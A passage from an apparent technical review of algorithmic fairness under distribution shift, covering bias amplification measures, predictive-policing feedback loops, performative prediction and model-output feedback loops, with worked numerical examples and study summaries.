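This is a worst case. A group's 50% selection rate won't change if the inputs that shift don't affect the model's decisions. The result also concerns differences in percentage points. If a model selects 2% of both groups and one group's rate falls to 1%, the gap is only 1 point, but the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. The impact ratio, which New York City's rules use, can therefore be very sensitive to small changes when selection rates are low.

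#### How well the bound works

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with US census survey data on about 1.6 million people from 2014 to 2018. Their classifiers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were men and women. When they trained a classifier in one state and applied it in another, several inputs shifted much more than the outcome, so they used the covariate shift bound, which was useful only for some choices of cut-off. Within a state, the outcome shifted more than the inputs between 2014 and 2018, so they used a separate bound for label shift, which overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude.

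The variance of the weights, or chi-squared divergence, also appears in other guarantees. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C³F)* (2025) uses it to bound how far covariate shift can reduce the share of a group's cases in which a model's set of possible answers contains the right one. A larger variance also means a smaller effective sample size, so reweighted source data give the least precise estimates for the shifts that could widen the gap most.

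*FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to collect, bounds the gap between groups' average predictions in terms of the target population alone. This gap can be large only if predictions vary substantially between inputs and the groups differ substantially in their inputs. The paper's fairness guarantee does not cover inputs outside the range of the data used for learning. Chen and colleagues' bound has a similar limit because its weights require overlap.

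### When base rates change within groups

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a different kind of shift, label shift within each group. They assume that P(X|Y, G) is stable but that each group's base rate can change by a different amount, as when a disease becomes more common in one demographic group while its symptoms stay the same. They prove that the true and false positive rates of any fixed classifier then do not change in any group, so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds before the shift still satisfies it afterwards.

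Demographic parity usually does not survive, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate p:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The earlier hiring test passes 80% of suitable candidates and 10% of unsuitable ones. If half the candidates in both groups are suitable, it passes 45% of each group and satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. If the suitable share of one group then falls to 30%, the test passes 31% of that group. The demographic parity gap is now 14 points, while the gaps in true and false positive rates are still zero.

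Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only in special cases. In one, its true and false positive rates are equal, so it cannot tell good candidates from bad. Otherwise, the change in base rate multiplied by TPR − FPR must be the same for both groups. The hiring test would therefore keep demographic parity only if both base rates changed by the same number of percentage points. A more accurate classifier has a larger TPR − FPR, so the same difference in base rates produces a larger gap. Chen and colleagues' bound for label shift contains the same factor, and they describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer.

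Other measures can change even when equalised odds still holds. In the group whose base rate dropped, the share of candidates passing the hiring test who are suitable falls from 89% to 77%, and the test's error rate falls from 15% to 13%. This opens a 2-point gap in error rates between the groups.

In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalised odds gap stayed at about 3 points at every size of shift, while the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 20 points. They varied the base rates and kept P(X|Y, G) fixed, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that real shifts take this form. Asiaee and Aryan suggest credit risk as one setting where P(X|Y, G) may stay fixed. That is debatable, because income and job security partly cause repayment, and the rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when inputs cause the outcome.

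The lender's estimates of repayment and the true positive rate depend heavily on which assumption it makes. Suppose it knows only that half of group B's new applicants have the rare profile. Under covariate shift, 60% of group B would repay, and the true positive rate would have fallen from 94% to 79%. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, only about 40% would repay, and the true positive rate would still be 94%. The new applicants' inputs and predictions are the same in both cases, so the lender would need to learn whether some of them repaid their loans to tell which assumption is right.

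## When does a model exaggerate the bias in its training data?

In the cases so far, gaps between groups grew because the mix of inputs changed. A model can also produce a larger gap than the one in its training labels even if the new data have exactly the same mix as the training data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured bias amplification in models that label photographs. For each activity, they calculated the share of people doing it who were women, first in the training labels and then in the model's predictions for new photographs. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the labels and 84% in the predictions, so the amplification for cooking was 0.18. The overall measure averages this difference across activities, using whichever gender had the larger share in the training labels. It was 0.050 for 212 activities and 0.036 for 66 kinds of object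 in a second set of photographs. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the average was 0.072 for activities where one gender had more than 70% of the labels.

The calculation assumes that the new photographs have the same distribution as the training data, so it works without their true labels. If women really made up 84% of the cooks in the new photographs, a model that labelled every cook correctly would also score 0.18.

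### A measure with a direction

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies three faults in this measure. The first is that it counts only the group with the larger share of an outcome. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men in a dataset are painting. A model that labels every woman correctly but misses the 10 men who are painting raises women's share of the painters from 80% to 100%, and scores 0.20. A model that labels every man correctly but labels all 50 women as painters raises the share only to 83%, and scores 0.03. Yet both models make ten mistakes and exaggerate the difference between women and men equally.

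The measure also ignores the sizes of the groups. In the second set of photographs, men made up 71% of the people overall but appeared in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens were linked to women. The measure treated ovens as linked to men because men appeared in more than half of those pictures. The model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, and the measure showed this as a 0.10 reduction in bias.

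Finally, the measure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been predicting keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or wrongly labelling people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but labelled the person as a man in 78% of the pictures that contained a keyboard.

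Their own measure keeps the two directions apart. For the effect of group on a single predicted outcome, it is:

amplification = (1/k) Σ s_g × [P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Y = 1 | G = g)]

The sum runs over the k groups. The sign s_g is +1 if the outcome is more common in group g than in the whole population, and −1 otherwise. With several outcomes, the measure averages over those too. For the opposite direction, from outcome to group, the bracket becomes P(Ĝ = g | Y = 1) − P(G = g | Y = 1), where Ĝ is the model's predicted group. A lender that does not predict its applicants' groups needs only the first version.

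Suppose the labels are positive for 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a model predicts positive outcomes for 70% and 30%. The predicted rate is 0.10 too high for the first group and 0.10 too low for the second. Both errors widen the difference between the groups, so the amplification is (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. The simpler measure in *BRIDGE the Gap*, the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the labels, gives 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for the same case. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

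The directional measure also misses bias amplification when both groups have the same rate in the labels. In that case, no group gets a positive sign, so a rise for one group and an equal fall for the other cancel out. *DPA* (2024) shows in simulations that the measure stays at zero on balanced data however biased the predictions are, and proposes an alternative based on how well one variable predicts the other.

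Wang and Russakovsky also found that much of the original result for objects depended on a cut-off. The model labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of pictures, but the true figure was 71.2%. After they moved the cut-off so that the two figures matched, amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

An amplification score of zero means only that the predictions are as skewed as the labels, so a model with that score can still be unfair. In the worked example, a model that satisfied demographic parity by predicting 50% for both groups would score −0.10. For COMPAS, the criminal risk score, Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, but a large gap in false positive rates at all realistic cut-offs.

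### Why an accurate classifier can amplify bias

In the worked case, suppose group membership is the only useful predictor. The most accurate classifier then predicts a positive outcome for everyone in the first group, because 60% of them have one, and a negative outcome for everyone in the second, because only 40% have a positive one. This is an amplification of 0.40, and the classifier is wrong about 40% of people. A classifier that guessed at random to reproduce the 60% and 40% rates would not amplify the bias, but it would be wrong about 48% of people.

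The exaggeration comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. A calibrated model would give everyone in the first group a score of 0.6 and everyone in the second a score of 0.4, and those scores are no more skewed than the labels.

Better clues reduce the effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived how far the most accurate classifier over-predicts the more common outcome when the inputs follow a normal distribution for each outcome:

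over-prediction = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2)

Here p is the share of cases with the more common outcome, D is the distance between the two outcomes' average inputs in standard deviations, β is −ln(p/(1 − p))/D, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula describes a single population, but it also applies to each group in the worked case. The table shows the results for a classifier that uses group membership and one other clue, assuming the clue is equally informative in both groups.

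| Distance D | Predicted positive, first group | Predicted positive, second group | Error rate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 6.5% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 61.6% | 38.4% | 15.4% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 29.5% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.198 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.400 |

Amplification is negligible when the input features predict the label well, but it grows quickly once they predict it poorly. Leino and colleagues point out that removing this part of the amplification makes the classifier less accurate.

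They also found a kind of bias amplification that developers can remove. Weak features are inputs only slightly related to the outcome. Stochastic gradient descent, a common training method that adjusts a model in small steps, tends to give them too much weight when training data are scarce. If most weak features point towards the same outcome, the excess weight adds up and the model predicts that outcome too often. In simulated data with equally common outcomes and 1,000 weak features, a logistic regression predicted one outcome 24 percentage points too often. More training data reduced the problem.

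Removing weak features helped on real data too. A neural network that predicted whether people in photographs were labeled "attractive" over-predicted one answer by 7.7 points. Removing its weak features reduced the over-prediction to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. These results concern how often a model predicts an outcome across everyone in the data. They would imply a wider gap between groups only if the weak features were more common in one group, which Leino and colleagues did not measure.

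### Controlled experiments

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built a task in which they could set the bias themselves. They took standard sets of small pictures, including Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object and animal), and randomly labelled half of the classes positive and half negative. They then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, a change that models can easily recognise. They inverted a share 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones, so ε sets the strength of the bias. At ε = 0.1, 60% of the normal pictures and 40% of the inverted ones are positive, as in the worked case. They used the directional measure and averaged over 20 random assignments so that the results would not depend on one division of the classes.

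Amplification was zero when the data contained no bias, and the models consistently amplified intermediate levels of bias. Amplification generally grew with the strength of the bias in the data until that bias was close to its maximum, where models cannot exaggerate it further.

Amplification fell and then rose with capacity, meaning how complex a pattern a model can fit. Small or heavily restricted models amplified bias most. Hall and colleagues suggest that these models could pick up the inversion but not the harder differences between classes. Amplification rose again in the largest models, perhaps because they could use both kinds of clue and so become more confident, though Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation between overconfidence and amplification. Minimising amplification took a stronger restriction on the model's weights than maximising accuracy did, so developers may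 have to choose between lower amplification and higher accuracy.

Beyond a certain training set size, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, and Hall and colleagues think those models learned accidental quirks of their few examples instead of the general bias.

Amplification depended throughout on how easily the model could recognise the group. Early in training, models became accurate on pictures that fitted the bias but did badly on the rest, so amplification was high. It fell as they learned to recognise the classes. When Hall and colleagues had the model predict inversion instead, and used the type of object to define the group, early training dampened the bias.

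A further test used images that blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. Models dampened the bias when the class picture was much more visible. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible, and became positive as that picture grew more dominant. These results agree with the calculation above, though the tasks were still yes-or-no and the groups artificial.

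### A theory with a different definition

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification in terms of test error. They compare one model trained on both groups with two models, each trained on one group. Bias is amplified, in their sense, if the gap between the groups' test errors is larger for the joint model than for the separate models. A model can show this kind of amplification without skewing its predictions relative to the labels, and vice versa.

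One theoretical analysis of bias amplification derives the errors for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and uses random combinations of the inputs to represent models of different sizes. In this analysis, amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation, if the groups differ in other ways, such as how their inputs relate to the outcome.

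Part of the explanation is that a model is unstable when it has about as many parameters as training cases, because it can only just fit them all and noise in the data has a large effect. A joint model trained on all the data reaches this point at twice the size of a separate model trained on half of it. When there are more inputs than cases, the joint model's error gap peaks at that size, while the separate models have already passed their own peak.

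Joint training can also help. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong training labels. Neural networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a single network trained on both did about equally well on each because it could learn from the cleaner red examples. The theory assumes linear models and roughly normally distributed data, so it's more useful for suggesting causes than for predicting the size of the effect in a large neural network.

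### Newer models

Testing whether a text or image generator amplifies bias requires its training data, which companies often keep private. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, used OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data. They counted male and female words near the names of 220 occupations in a sample of the training text and in text that the model wrote. On average, the split between male and female words differed from 50/50 by 25 percentage points in the training text and by 35 points in the base model's output, so the base model exaggerated the bias.

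After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the figure fell to 21 points. Another version, also trained on preferred and rejected answers, over-represented women in most occupations. The comparison isn't exact, because the base model completed statements while the tuned versions answered questions.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar change in the newer OLMo 3. They asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning and 3.14 times as high after the last stage of training. But most of these occupations skewed male in the instruction-tuning data, so the model was not simply exaggerating that skew. The differences between occupations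 persisted.

Many other tests compare a model's output with the real workforce instead of the model's training data. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures with four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On average, the share of women in the pictures was 27 percentage points below their share of US workers in the oldest version, 31 points below in the third and 20 points below in the newest. Even for ten occupations historically held mostly by women, 58% of the pictures showed men. That reverses the pattern in the workforce, so "amplification" describes it poorly. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that image generators almost always exaggerated the male majority in male-dominated jobs, but that results for female-dominated jobs depended on the model family.

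*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested ten language models on three datasets and split group differences into separate causal effects. Depending on the model, between 15% and 44% of the effects were stronger than in the real data, and no model consistently weakened the effects.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model choose pronouns for various occupations. Its amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, and −0.125 relative to US workforce figures.

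### What this has to do with shift

The classifier experiments above used test data similar to the training data, so they do not show how amplification changes when the inputs do. The loan example shows that it can grow. When the lender approves only applicants with the common profile, its selection rate is initially 2 percentage points above the repayment rate in group A and 1 point below it in group B, so amplification is (0.02 + 0.01)/2 = 0.015. After the campaign aimed at group B, the shortfall in that group grows to 10 points and amplification rises to (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06, although the lender's rule does not use group membership.

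A deployed model keeps its old rule when its other clues become less informative, so whether group-linked clues then have more influence on its predictions depends on how the other clues get worse. The earlier table may seem to show that this influence always grows, but each row describes a different classifier, the best one for that quality of clue.

The classifier for D = 2 predicts positive outcomes for 61.6% of one group and 38.4% of the other. If a form stops asking for the clue and the software fills in the average for everyone, only group membership distinguishes people. The predicted rates become 100% and 0%, and amplification rises from 0.016 to 0.40. This is covariate shift, because people with an average value already had a 60% chance of a positive outcome in one group and a 40% chance in the other. If the values are instead shuffled at random within each group, this is concept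 shift, because the clue no longer helps predict the outcome. Each group keeps the same mix of values, so the predicted rates don't change and amplification stays at 0.016, but the error rate rises from 15% to 48%. If the values become extremely noisy, both groups' predicted rates move towards 50% and the model dampens the bias.

Hall and colleagues came close to testing the argument with blended pictures, but they trained a new model for each blend. Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in photographs and found that models then relied more on nearby objects to predict gender. Bias amplification in these gender predictions rose from 0.027 to 0.049 with full masks. Wang and Russakovsky also appear to have trained separate models for each condition, so neither experiment shows how a fixed model responds to such changes.

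Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave a fixed model different inputs. They asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using short prompts that did not mention gender. The generated pictures were on average 12.57 points further from an even gender split than training pictures whose captions named the same occupation.

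However, 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, often because it was unusual for the job. They stated it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures, but 10% of those whose captions did not state gender. They also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. Comparing the prompts only with similar captions that did not state gender cut the average amplification to 4.35 points. With the training captions themselves as prompts, it was 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that did not state gender.

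Most of the apparent amplification was therefore due to covariate shift between captions and prompts. Given vague text, the model largely reproduced the stronger skew of vague captions in its training data. The remaining amplification was larger for captions that didn't state gender. This is consistent with the fallback argument, but the study did not isolate that cause.

#### Are spurious correlation and group imbalance equivalent?

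*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) claims a much closer connection between bias and shift. A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the outcome that holds in the training data but not in general. Mehta measures its strength, α, as the attribute's frequency among positive cases minus its frequency among negative ones. The paper claims that when the outcomes are equally common, a spurious correlation of strength α lowers accuracy for the worst-served group as much as an imbalance of r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) would.

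The formula is close to an identity, because Mehta defines r as the ratio of positive to negative cases among people with the same attribute. In the worked case, with groups of equal size, the first group makes up 60% of the positive cases and 40% of the negative ones, so α is 0.2 and the formula gives r = 1.5, which is just the group's ratio of 60 positive cases to 40 negative ones. The two numbers describe the same table of counts, so their agreement is not evidence of how two different problems affect a model.

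The proof also has a serious flaw. It uses Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum for the error rate, as if it set a maximum. The results are hard to reconcile too. The paper reports worst-group accuracies of 47.2% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 71.2% on Adult, a set of income records. These differ by 24 points, but the paper's equivalence test gives the difference as 3.7 points.

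An imbalance in group sizes affects a model differently from a spurious correlation. If 90% of the training cases come from one group but half of each group has a positive outcome, group membership doesn't predict the outcome. The smaller group may still get worse predictions because the model has few examples of it, and collecting more would help. If instead 60% of one group and 40% of the other have a positive outcome, group membership is correlated with the outcome, and adding more cases with the same rates won't remove the correlation.

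## How do a model's own decisions change the data it later sees?

When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, its actions help produce the next batch of data. Its decisions can determine which cases are recorded, people can change their behaviour in response to the model, and the model's outputs can enter later training data. Researchers have studied these feedback loops almost entirely in simulations, and the main field studies concern policing.

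### Decisions determine which cases enter the records

Police learn of crimes from residents' reports and from what officers see on patrol. Predictive policing software uses records of both to forecast where crime will occur. Officers may then record more crime in an area partly because the software sent them there.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on police records and recorded which places it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Drug arrests were concentrated around two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The algorithm would have targeted black residents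 at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

That disparity came from already skewed records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its later data. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the targeted places relative to everywhere else.

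Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra patrols would make the records unrepresentative even if they were representative at first. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police turned the software down, so the Oakland case remains hypothetical.

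#### Two areas with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a crime record, and its colour shows whether the record is from area A or area B. Every day, one officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

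Suppose the urn starts with one record from each area, and the officer finds one crime on every visit to either area. One possible run is:

| Visit | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Records from A | Records from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | B | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | A | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 67% | A | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 71% | A | 6 | 2 |

Area A now has three quarters of the records and a 75% chance of the next visit, although both areas have the same amount of crime. Lopsided runs like this are common. After six visits, the number made to A is equally likely to be anything from zero to six, so each split has a one in seven chance. If the officer had chosen between the areas by tossing a fair coin each day, an even split would have had a 31% chance and six visits to A less than 2%.

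As records accumulate, each new one changes the areas' shares less, so the shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting records and gives no information about crime. With one record from each area at the start, area A's final share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the urn starts with 20 records from A and 10 from B, area A's share averages two thirds over many runs. When crime rates are equal, feedback preserves the original skew on average, though it may increase or reduce that skew in any single run.

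If two areas' crime rates differ even slightly, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, where the officer ends up always visiting B. This can take extremely long. Ignoring chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1, so from an even start, A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their initial number before B held 90% of the total.

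Patrols converge on the higher-crime area faster if crime rates differ more or the system discards old records. In a simulation based on Oakland data, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the higher-crime area of two, which had only 56.7% of their combined drug crime. Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because they enter the data regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports count equally with crimes found on patrol, and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, the higher-crime area gets about 60% of patrols under the urn model's formula.

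#### The proposed correction

Ensign and colleagues' solution is to discard a larger share of the records from the area that police visit more often. Suppose officers make 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and find crime on 10% of visits to each. These visits produce 90 crime records from A and 10 from B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves nine from each, which matches the equal crime rates.

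This correction randomly deletes records to get the same effect as an importance weight, which counts some cases less. Both require overlap, because there are no patrol records to keep from an area that officers never visit. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right split, while the uncorrected ones varied widely between runs. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if the crimes that police find or residents report do not reflect true crime rates.

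In the urn model, crime at each place stays the same, but the chance that a crime is recorded rises with patrols. For a model that predicts recorded crime, this is concept shift. A lender that learns outcomes only for the applicants it approves faces covariate shift between those applicants and all applicants, provided its approvals depend only on recorded inputs.

### Evidence from policing

The direction of the bias can vary between cities. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. On average, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased than hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime has been high. But predictive policing's bias grew faster, so it could become the worse option over a longer period. When trained on all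 crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and one hot spots method both drifted towards sending more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

In a field experiment in Los Angeles, PredPol chose the hotspots officers went to on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reports that the rate of minority arrests was about the same under both methods, but officers made more arrests in PredPol's hotspots. Semsar and colleagues point out that the experiment did not examine where police would concentrate after using the software for a long time. Similar arrest rates don't show that either method was unbiased, since analysts often rely on the same police records.

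*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used data from a large urban area on the places that software had flagged and on the crimes and arrests there. It found that the extra police presence reduced serious property crime. Patrols can therefore change the crime rate as well as the share of crimes that police record, and the urn model leaves out the change in the crime rate. Less crime would tend to weaken the feedback loop, while finding more of the remaining crime would strengthen it.

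Independent evidence is scarce because vendors have not released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021), which analysed actual PredPol predictions.

### People respond to the model

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Their framework also covers people who change their inputs to get a more favorable prediction. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ.

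A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would return the same model. Repeated retraining is certain to approach a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. After retraining, the distance between any two models is at most εβ/γ times what it was. When that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single model.

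To adapt one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, suppose 60% of one type of borrower and 40% of another would repay at the same interest rate. A bank sets rates according to its predictions, and repayment rises by 0.3 points for each point a prediction is above 50% and falls by 0.3 points for each point below. The first model predicts 60% and 40%. After deployment, 63% and 37% repay, so the second model predicts those figures. The third predicts 63.9% and 36.1%, and the sequence approaches 64.3% and 35.7%. At that limit the model is perfectly calibrated, but the bank's pricing has widened the gap between the two groups from 20 points to nearly 29.

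A stable model may not be the best one. In this example, predictions of 75% and 25% would give the lowest average squared error on the resulting data, even though the actual repayment rates would be 67.5% and 32.5%. This is because the more extreme predictions make the outcomes easier to predict.

Retraining may never settle if people react too strongly to a model's forecasts. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more always prevents an event and a lower forecast always lets it happen. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to settle if the loss function lacks the required smoothness or curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes these requirements by accepting a random mixture of successive models as the solution. The method applies to a broad class of learning algorithms,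 but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that an organisation may have to deploy many models first.

#### What kind of shift this causes

In the interest rate example, the borrowers' inputs stay the same but their chance of repaying changes, which is concept shift. In Perdomo and colleagues' main simulation, based on a credit dataset, applicants instead change inputs such as their number of open credit lines, and their outcomes stay the same. This is more than covariate shift, because the same inputs now describe a different mix of people, which changes P(Y|X).

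This can widen the gap in error rates between groups, as it does for the lender that approves only the common profile. Suppose half the applicants with the rare profile learn to make their records look common, without becoming more likely to repay. The repayment rate among applicants who appear to have the common profile falls from 95% to about 91%. The lender's error rate rises from 7% to 9.5% in group A and from 9% to 14% in group B, so the gap grows from 2 points to 4.5.

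If applicants with the rare profile instead stop applying, the result is covariate shift. The lender's error rate falls to 5% in both groups, and the lender approves everyone who applies, so the gaps in error and selection rates disappear. This happens only because the people it treated worst, more of whom were in group B, have left.

### Model outputs become training data

Google researchers once began watermarking their translation system's output because they worried about training it on its own translations. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this kind of feedback in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round of their setup, a developer adds m human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the current model, then trains a new model on all the data collected. The inputs always come from the same distribution.

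Let δ be the most by which training can make a model more biased than its training data. If δ does not grow as the data accumulate, the total amplification relative to the original human labels stays within:

amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

The limit is easiest to derive for the long run, when new examples dominate the training data. Suppose models have settled at an amplification of b. Their labels make up a share k/(m + k) of the data, so the data have an amplification of b × k/(m + k). Training adds at most δ to this, and solving b = b × k/(m + k) + δ gives the limit on b. The limit is five times δ if models supply 80% of new labels, and twice δ if they supply 50%. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

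δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. A classifier that always picks the likelier answer exaggerates the skew when it has few useful clues, as in the earlier worked case. In a feedback loop, its labels then make the next dataset more skewed. Labels drawn at random in the original proportions would keep the skew stable.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory by simulating the feedback on real and generated datasets. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

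Results were much worse for photographs of activities in which women made up 60–80% of the people. Women made up about 70% of the labels overall, but the first model predicted a woman in 90% of cases. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels, and to 95% when they supplied 50%. Predictions for male-dominated activities shifted further toward men. The theory did little to limit the possible bias here, because multiplying a δ of 20 points by five allows any result up to 100%.

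In these experiments, the feedback changes only the labels, so the training data undergo concept shift even if the world they describe does not change.

#### When the inputs are synthetic too

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a chain of classifiers, each of which labelled the data for the next. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On one set, the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds both grew by about 20 points. An image generator produced the pictures, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, its output was so unbalanced that even the first classifier did little better than chance. Some of the harm therefore came from poor synthetic pictures and not from the loop.

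In the next experiment, each generation of image generators learned from the previous generation's pictures, so both inputs and labels changed. The minority group eventually disappeared from the CelebA pictures. In one set of digits, the groups stayed fairly balanced, but the pictures converged on something like an "8". A developer could not easily have predicted which people or classes would remain in the pictures.

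Mixing in 50% real data greatly slowed the decline. But without an outside reference, developers could have missed the problem. The classifiers in the first chain had nearly 100% accuracy and an equalised odds gap close to zero when Wyllie and colleagues tested them against their predecessors' labels.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies it had written itself, and measured how well it identified the occupations of men and women from real biographies. When the model wrote its biographies by continuing the openings of human-written ones, a score for the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it instead wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth,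 when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before language ability does. The first round supports this, because the gap grew while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. But by the fifth round, those scores had dropped from 42% to 32% in one version and to 25%, the level of random guessing, in the other. The researchers also cite improving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but they measured it on each round's training data, which the model had largely written itself. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that its language ability was intact.

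## What have studies of real shifts found?

Most studies of real shifts avoid feedback loops. Researchers train a model on old records, apply it to records from later years or other places, and measure how its errors change. The model doesn't affect anyone's treatment, so any change comes from the people or from how their data was recorded. Gaps in error between groups have grown, shrunk and sometimes reversed.

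### Ten years in veterans' hospitals

Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. With data from 2013, they trained three random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Race was not an input. They then measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

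Accuracy in this study mostly depends on how many false alarms the models raised. The mortality model flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 3.8%, but only about 1% of patients died, so roughly 99% of its mistakes were false alarms. Women had fewer complications than men, and at the start the three models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women. But the true positive rate was lower for women than for men, by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model.

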